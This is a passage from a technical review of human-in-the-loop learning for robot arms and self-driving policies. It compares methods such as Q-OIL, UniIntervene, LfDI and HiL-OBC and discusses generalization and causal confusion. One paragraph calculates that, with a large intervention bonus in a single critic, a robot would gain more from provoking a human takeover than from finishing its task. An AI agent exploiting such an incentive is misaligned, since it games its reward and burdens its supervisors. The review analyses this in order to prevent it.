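In a separate study, four people trained robots with six algorithms on two of the tasks, in 48 runs. The progress model gave the same ranking of the algorithms by final success rate as the human experiments, a rank correlation of 1.0. The models based on single actions and on random takeovers matched the human ranking less closely. A random ordering of six algorithms would match perfectly with probability 1 in 720, but two of the six were versions of the team's own method, and PVP was not tested. The study supports using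 the model to compare these algorithms on simple arm tasks, but does not establish it as a general account of how people supervise.

### Keeping credit away from the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues also developed a learning method, Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning (Q-OIL), that treats corrections as hints about what to try. It gives each human step a bonus b on top of the task reward r, and uses two critics with different TD targets:

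- task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′);
- optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′).

The policy maximises the optimistic critic's values and also copies the human's actions to a small degree. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives the bonus. The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's action but not of the actions that led to the takeover. PVP has only one critic, so the high value of the human's action can spread to the actions that led to the takeover.

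The difference can be large even if the bonus is small. With b = 0.025, γ = 0.99 and a takeover of 30 steps, the bonuses in a single critic would add up to about 0.65 at the start of the takeover, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task. With b = 0.1, the total would be 2.6, and the robot would gain more from provoking a takeover than from finishing its task. With separate critics, the added value stays at b, however long the takeover lasts.

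The ablation results are consistent with this calculation. Simulated supervisors trained the robots with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The success rate was stable across this range with separate critics, but fell as the bonus increased with a single critic. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots that learn from whether an attempt succeeds. It credits the outcome only to the robot's steps after a takeover, because crediting the earlier steps would reinforce the mistakes that made the takeover necessary.

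On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. The team also used it to improve large pre-trained models on two tasks for a pair of arms:

| Task | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
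| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Same method without the bonus | 0% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Same method without the bonus | 30% | 23.8% |

The backpack result comes from 30 trials per method and is convincing for the policies tested, but the coffee result comes from only ten. In simulations, HG-DAgger performed about as well as Q-OIL when corrections were perfect, and Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors.

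All these experiments use robot arms and a reward for completing the task, so any lesson for reward-free driving is an inference. The problem of misplaced credit probably carries over, because it follows from how TD learning works. The solution does not carry over directly, because without a reward the task critic's values can all stay at 0. No information would then spread from takeovers to earlier states, and PVP did much worse without that spread. A reward-free method therefore needs to spread some values backwards without spreading the credit for a rescue.

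### A module that makes the corrections

If people step in when progress stalls, a trained network may be able to do the same. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a module that is meant to handle most corrections, leaving only the remaining cases to a human. It works in four steps:

1. Predict what will follow from the robot's current action, and estimate that future's value between 0 and 1. The value function learned from recordings of successful and failed attempts.
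2. Calculate a risk from the changes in value over the last eight steps.
3. If the risk is too high, find the most similar earlier situation in memory and the high-value state that followed it.
4. Take control and steer the robot towards that state for eight steps.

If V is the current value and ΔV_i is the change in value i steps ago, the risk is

R = (1 − V) · Σ 0.9^i · (0.005 − ΔV_i).

As printed, the rule makes the module step in when R reaches 0, which happens when the weighted average gain is at most 0.005 per step. A brief dip does not trigger it if the other recent steps made enough progress.

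Deng and colleagues added the module to HIL-SERL, a method that combines reinforcement learning with human corrections, and tested it on five tasks with a real arm:

| Method | Average success rate | Steps under human control in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned demonstrations | 54% | – |
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

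The human's share of the steps fell by 57%. The improvement in the success rate is less certain, since it amounts to 7 more successes in 100 trials. On two of the tasks, no longer calculating risk over time raised the human's share from 11.1% to 16.9% and lowered the success rate from 95% to 85%. This fits the finding that recent progress is a better signal than a single moment.

The module depends on an accurate value function and can fail in situations unlike those in its memory, so a human still has to handle rare or dangerous failures. Progress is also harder to judge in traffic, because a car waiting at a red light gets no closer to its destination. A module that counted the wait as a failure would drive through the light.

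### How late drivers react

Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person supervises, much as a person supervises a HACO or PVP agent during training. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept 6,206 for analysis. They excluded the other 62% because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, or because the situation was unclear. Many takeovers therefore reflect the driver's plans rather than a bad action by the car. A HACO or PVP agent already has its route, so its supervisor should take over less often for such reasons.

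In 2,031 of the remaining cases, the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it reached a lower value in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover, or 12 steps at MetaDrive's usual rate. The driver's actions during that time may still be correct, because braking takes time to work. But the danger began before the takeover, whereas PVP assigns its −1 to the actions the agent proposes once the human is in control.

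They also fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers and used it to calculate how an average driver would have approached the vehicle ahead during the previous second. If the car closed the gap faster than the average driver would have, by an extra 1% of the gap per second, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. As with the robot arms, the takeover depended on how the situation had developed. This measure improved predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

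Inattention adds delay. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. That is 19 to 257 steps, whereas the network that stood in for the human in AIM's tests responded at once. If the automation fails without warning, the driver may not respond in time. In a study described in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after such a failure. Research reviewed in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) found that drivers occupied with something else reacted more slowly and left the lane more often. HACO's cosine cost offers limited protection, since it spares the agent a penalty only if the agent is already correcting itself when the human takes over.

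### Learning from a late takeover

Researchers have long tried to account for delayed human feedback by assuming a distribution for the delay and spreading the feedback over recent actions. But *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) warns that the wrong distribution can greatly affect performance. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, instead asked supervisors how late they had been. In their driving simulator, people sometimes failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash.

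Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) uses a rating from 1, for a takeover after a minor mistake, to 4, for one that came too late. It compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as slow to step in during the first as during the second. A network learns the cost of each action from many such comparisons, so nobody has to decide which step was at fault. The policy copies the supervisor's corrections and avoids high-cost actions elsewhere.

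| Test | Measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Distance, in simulator units | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Motorway | Crashed or left the road | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | Completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout | Crashed or left the road | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Left turn at a junction | Completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Left turn at a junction | Crashed or left the road | 40% | 45% | 44% |

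LfDI's advantage was large on the motorway, moderate at the roundabout and unclear at the junction. On the motorway it also learned from extra drives with no supervisor, but its failure rate was still only 50% when those drives were left out. When preset delay levels replaced the supervisors' own ratings, the failure rate was 58%, so accurate ratings matter.

These results do not isolate the effect of delay, because the methods differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues isolated that effect using a simulated humanoid robot and a program as the supervisor. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different delays, and its average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

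## 2026: how far the policies carry over to unseen traffic

A supervisor can correct the agent only on the roads where it trains, but the finished policy has to drive on others. The main driving studies of proxy values nearly all include a test on unfamiliar roads. What counts as unfamiliar ranges from a new starting point in the same town to a different town:

| Study | Training | Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
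|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO and PVP, MetaDrive | 50 generated scenes | 50 others | Road layout, positions of cars and obstacles | Map generator, sensors, other cars' driving rules, types of road user |
| H-DSAC, MetaDrive | 20 generated scenes | 10 others | As above | As above |
| PVP, Grand Theft Auto V | Two scenes | One other | Location, traffic | Game, sensors, other cars' driving rules |
| HACO, CARLA | Town 1 | Town 2 | Whole street network | Simulator, view from above |
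| PVP, CARLA | Town 1 | Town 1 | Starting points, route lengths | Streets, simulator, view from above |
| H-DSAC, campus | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route, people and vehicles on it | Vehicle, sensors, campus, types of road user |

MetaDrive builds its test maps from the same kinds of road block as its training maps, in new arrangements. A test map may contain a roundabout of a size the agent has never met, but the agent has driven round other roundabouts. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes PGDrive, MetaDrive's forerunner, which gives each car a random target speed and an aggressive or conservative style. But all the cars follow the same kind of rule for keeping their distance, in training and in testing. MetaDrive's generated scenes also contain no pedestrians or cyclists, a limitation that Li and colleagues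 acknowledge. A high score on the test maps therefore shows that the agent has not just memorised the training roads, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a driver who breaks the rules.

The precision of a success rate also depends on the number of test maps. If the map alone determines whether a journey succeeds, repeating the journey adds no information, and a success rate of 83% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 50 maps and 12 points with ten. The ± figures in the published tables don't include this uncertainty, because they measure variation between training runs tested on the same maps.

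The tables for HACO, PVP and H-DSAC give success rates for the test maps but not for the training maps. They therefore don't show whether a policy with an 83% success rate on the test maps drives much better or no better on the maps it trained on.

### The case for generality

Peng and colleagues conclude from the separate test maps that PVP's policies generalise. They also point to PVP's success across a range of environments, control devices and inputs. Li and colleagues make a similar argument from HACO's CARLA test, and they expect live corrections to reduce distribution shift. In the H-DSAC paper, Li and colleagues describe the manoeuvres on the second campus route as evidence of strong generalisation.

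The range of environments is good evidence that the algorithm is general, but weaker evidence that any one policy generalizes, because the agent learned a new policy in each environment. None of these studies trained a policy in one simulator and tested it in another.

How much this matters depends on the use. If an hour of supervision is enough to train a delivery robot for one campus, its operator can repeat the training at the next. The owner of an ordinary car can't retrain it for every unfamiliar town, so its policy has to generalise.

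### More maps, and a different kind of map

In the early MetaDrive test, Li and colleagues trained SAC and PPO agents on sets of generated maps, the smallest containing a single map. Training on more maps narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and new roads. All the agents learned from MetaDrive's reward, without a human, and the team repeated each experiment five times.

Agents trained on more maps also crashed and left the road much less often on new maps. With enough training maps, they drove about as well on new maps as on familiar ones. In a separate safety experiment, PPO agents trained on few maps had a high crash cost on new maps even when their crash cost in training was low.

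Li and colleagues found that agents also overfit to the traffic density they trained with, which is a reason to vary the traffic as well as the roads. They define density as the number of cars per lane per 10 metres, so a density of 0.1 puts 20 cars on a kilometre of two-lane road.

Nobody appears to have repeated the map experiment with human takeovers, and the result may not carry over exactly. A 300-metre journey at 30 km/h takes 360 steps. If that is typical, HACO makes about 83 journeys in its 30,000 training steps, or fewer than two on each of its 50 maps. A reinforcement learning agent makes about 2,800 journeys in a million training steps, or 56 per map. HACO therefore has much less opportunity to memorise a map, but it gets little practice on each one, so adding maps without adding human time may help it less. Replacing the human supervisor with a trained network, as in the AIM and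 PPL experiments, could test this without using human time.

More maps of the same kind may also not be enough. In the MetaDrive study, Li and colleagues imported real road layouts and traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and divided them into 1,000 training cases and 100 test cases. They ran three experiments:

- SAC agents trained on more of the real cases drove better in the real test cases.
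- PPO agents trained on more generated maps did not drive any better in the real test cases.
- When each training set contained 100 cases, SAC agents did better in the real test cases as the share of real training cases rose from 0% to 100%.

The second result matters most for proxy values, because HACO, PVP and H-DSAC all used generated maps in MetaDrive. It suggests that their scores on new generated maps don't predict how well they would drive on real road layouts. The study included no takeover method, so this is an inference from agents trained with a reward.

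In the Waymo test, the recorded cars repeated their original movements and did not react to the agent. If the agent pulled out in front of a car, that car kept going even if a real driver would have braked. This may have made the scenes harder than real traffic.

### Where no label reaches

PVP's labels and TD learning set values only for states in the agent's memory. Any other state gets its value only from the network's tendency to give similar inputs similar values. Li and colleagues say H-DSAC extrapolates its labels to unlabelled states.

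After training, the actor chooses the car's actions without the critic. The actor was trained only on recorded states, so bounding the critic's values, as PVP does, doesn't make the actor's choices sensible in new situations.

Extrapolation can work well when the gaps between states are small. HACO's values were low around a merging car and a row of cones, even at positions where the researchers had placed the car by hand. In the campus trial, however, takeovers jumped when pedestrians and cyclists appeared, which is direct evidence that a proxy-value policy can fail when the traffic changes more. More supervision helped, but it would not be available to a car driving alone.

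The policy's inputs may make such a change harder to handle. In both MetaDrive and the campus vehicle, the policy receives its surroundings as 240 distances. If these are evenly spaced around the car, they are 1.5 degrees apart. Beyond 19 metres, the gap between neighbouring measurements is more than half a metre, so a pedestrian could stand between them. At 30 km/h, the car covers 19 metres in 2.3 seconds.

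A single set of distances also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. This may matter little in MetaDrive, because cars keep to their lanes and their positions largely predict their movements. But a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out, and the distances are the same in both cases. The policy would need several successive measurements to distinguish them.

### Misleading cues

Giving a policy more information, such as a history of recent measurements, can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard. When the human brakes for a pedestrian, the dashboard's brake light comes on. A cloned policy can predict the human's braking almost perfectly from the light, without learning to respond to pedestrians. When the policy drives alone, the light stays off until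 it brakes, so it doesn't brake.

This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the human's action but does not cause it. Testing on recorded human driving won't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking stop occurring together only when the policy controls the car.

de Haan and colleagues reproduce an example from Grand Theft Auto V. Two cloned policies had the same network design and a view from above, but one also received the car's recent path:

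| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The policy with more information predicted the human better but drove about half as far. The collision counts vary too much to be convincing by themselves, but this policy did worse on all three driving measures. de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler tasks when they added the previous action to the policy's input. In the video game Pong, this reduced both the prediction error on new demonstrations and the score.

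*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this version the copycat problem. People usually steer much as they did a moment ago, so repeating the last action is a good prediction until the road bends. Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related fault in realistic simulated driving, the inertia problem. When a car is stationary in the recordings, it usually stays stationary for the next moment. The cloned policy learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so once the car stops, it may never restart. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that simply making the car speed up can cause collisions instead.

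In MetaDrive, HACO and PVP agents receive the car's own speed and steering as inputs, so they have access to the same false cues. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that each extra input of this kind makes the training data sparser, because the data must cover more combinations of values.

Takeovers should offer some protection. If the agent sits still at a green light, the human takes over and accelerates, which clearly shows the agent what to do from a stop. PVP also labels the agent's choice to remain still as −1, a signal that cloning lacks. Codevilla and colleagues name two ways to separate causes from false cues. One is to use an explicit causal model, and the other is to collect demonstrations in states the policy itself has reached, as takeovers do.

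de Haan and colleagues used a similar principle to repair a confused policy. They trained one network to drive with many different subsets of its inputs, then asked an expert what to do in the states where these versions disagreed most. The answers showed which inputs mattered. This needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger did. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, though, so the method depends on first compressing the observation into a small number of meaningful factors. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid expert questions by varying the state in which each demonstration starts, and use the results to hide misleading inputs. They tested this on two simple control tasks, not on driving.

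Takeovers probably don't fully protect a policy from learning misleading cues. In a takeover of 30 steps, the human may change the steering abruptly at the first step and then steer smoothly for the other 29, so the policy could still match most of the human data by copying the last action. A supervisor's habits can also create new cues. If every broken-down car in training stands behind a warning triangle, the policy may learn to brake for triangles and ignore the car.

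The HACO, PVP and H-DSAC papers don't test for causal confusion, so its presence in proxy-value policies can only be inferred from work on behavior cloning. PVP had trouble pulling away when trained without equal sampling, which may be due to the inertia problem and not only to a shortage of examples. Retraining the policy without its speed input would help separate the two explanations.

### Rare events and the amount of driving

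Codevilla and colleagues point out that most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and the rest consists of many situations that are each rare. A human can't correct the agent in a situation that never comes up. An event that happens on average once in ten hours of driving has about an 8% chance of occurring during HACO's 50-minute training session.

PVP makes good use of a rare event once it has occurred. If a takeover involving a cyclist provides 30 of the 14,600 human steps in the keyboard experiment, and each batch contains 50 human steps, then one of those 30 appears about once in ten updates, so the agent keeps training on it. But all 30 steps come from a single occasion, so the agent can learn what the human did for that cyclist without learning how to deal with cyclists in general.

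Other methods get their robustness from far more driving data, and they use a reward. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of human city driving. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenarios, adding the reward reduced failures by more than 38%.

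At 30 km/h, HACO's training session covers about 25 km, less than a six-thousandth of the distance in Waymo's recordings. The event that occurs once in ten hours would appear about 500 times in those recordings. Even so, imitation alone was not enough in the hardest cases. Adding ordinary takeovers may therefore not be enough for a proxy-value method either.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, trained a driving policy without human driving data. Simulated cars drove a total of 1.6 billion km among one another, all learning from a reward. The resulting policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including tests in recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

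This result seems to conflict with the MetaDrive experiment, where more generated maps did not help in real scenes. One possible reason is that MetaDrive's agents practised among cars that followed fixed rules, while in self-play the other drivers kept changing as they learned. The two experiments also differ enormously in scale, so comparing them can't show whether the traffic caused the difference.

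Self-play can produce rare conflicts in large numbers because a simulated crash does no real damage. HACO and PVP need a person for every minute of training, so they cannot come close to this scale, but they can learn on a real vehicle in an afternoon and adopt a particular person's way of driving. In principle, a policy could learn basic skills from large-scale simulation and then local habits from a few takeovers. C-HAC tried the opposite order, with human guidance first and the reward afterwards.

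### Takeovers for larger driving models

Some recent work starts from a trained driving model and uses takeovers to correct it. The production-car study by Ren and colleagues used recorded takeovers. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected live corrections in CARLA for three existing systems, using a method they call Human-in-the-Loop Online Behavior Cloning (HiL-OBC). One of the systems, LMDrive, uses a large language model to follow directions in everyday language.

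HiL-OBC has no proxy values. A small network receives three camera images and the car's motion, and learns to predict both the human's action and the probability P that a takeover is necessary. The car then executes a mixture:

action = P · (predicted human action) + (1 − P) · (original model's action).

In one of the paper's examples, the original model steers −0.16 and the human −0.34. If P is 0.75, the car steers −0.295. Mixing works well when the two actions are similar. But if the model steers left around an obstacle and the human steers right, an even mixture sends the car straight at it.

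During data collection, a formula can also start a takeover. It adds up three signs of trouble:

0.2 · max(0, d_min − d) + 0.4 · |e| + 0.4 · (1 − cos(s, ŝ)).

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d_min is the distance the car should keep, and e is the car's deviation from the planned path. The last term measures how far the car's state is from the expected one. HiL-OBC has no reward, but this formula reintroduces a hand-written judgement of bad driving, with weights that someone has to choose.

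Shi and colleagues tested the method on LangAuto, a set of CARLA routes with instructions in ordinary language. The driving score combines route completion with a violation score, where 1 means no violations:

| Routes | Version | Driving score | Route completion | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | LMDrive | 27.0 | 46.9% | 0.724 |
| Long | With HiL-OBC | 35.6 | 54.8% | 0.650 |
| Short | LMDrive | 50.4 | 61.2% | 0.745 |
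| Short | With HiL-OBC | 64.0 | 73.1% | 0.856 |
| Very short | LMDrive | 52.1 | 64.7% | 0.787 |
| Very short | With HiL-OBC | 72.6 | 79.9% | 0.920 |

The corrections clearly helped on the very short routes. On the long ones, the car got further but its violation score got worse, and the same happened with the other two systems. The abstract's claim of fewer violations is true only of the very short routes.

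The 32% gain in driving score on long routes is also doubtful. Multiplying average completion by average violation score gives 35.6 for HiL-OBC, exactly its published driving score, but 34.0 for LMDrive, whose published score is 27.0. A benchmark can legitimately multiply the two figures for each route before averaging, which gives a different result. But if the paper calculated the two driving scores in different ways, most of the gain disappears.

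Training on a fixed recording of corrections, without repeated rounds of driving and correction, gave a driving score of 12.7, less than half that of the original LMDrive, probably because of distribution shift. Corrections from inexperienced drivers worked almost as well as those from experienced ones, with scores of 34.5 and 35.6 on the long routes. Shi and colleagues suggest that the corrections were simple enough for anyone to make.

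The human corrections covered eight CARLA towns and 16 combinations of weather and light, a much wider range than in HACO's or PVP's CARLA tests. But the corrections came from LangAuto's routes, and the paper describes no separate test routes, so the scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test roads. HACO's CARLA test is stricter in this respect because it uses an unseen town.

### Benchmarks with human traffic

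The LangAuto comparison includes no proxy-value method, and the HACO, PVP and H-DSAC papers report no results on LangAuto or on Waymo's recorded scenes. PVP's CARLA test borrowed its environment from NoCrash, the benchmark that Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, but it used the same town for training and testing. These studies therefore have no common score for ranking proxy values against large driving models or self-play.

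A common benchmark would still have to specify how the other cars behave. Cars with fixed rules react to the agent, but not quite as people do, and recorded cars move like people but don't react to the agent at all. Two recent projects put people into the simulation instead. Bi and Wang (2026), in *CommonRoad-Game*, argue that tests with people are necessary to judge whether a car interacts with others safely and efficiently, and they built a simulation framework to run them. A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, makes the same case for end-to-end driving models, because scripted cars often lack the strategic behaviour of human drivers.

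Such a test would suit HACO and PVP particularly well because their agents learned caution from supervisors who tended to brake, and their simulated traffic never took advantage of that caution. Human drivers might cut in front of a car that always gives way, which could leave it waiting at a busy junction for a long time without crashing.
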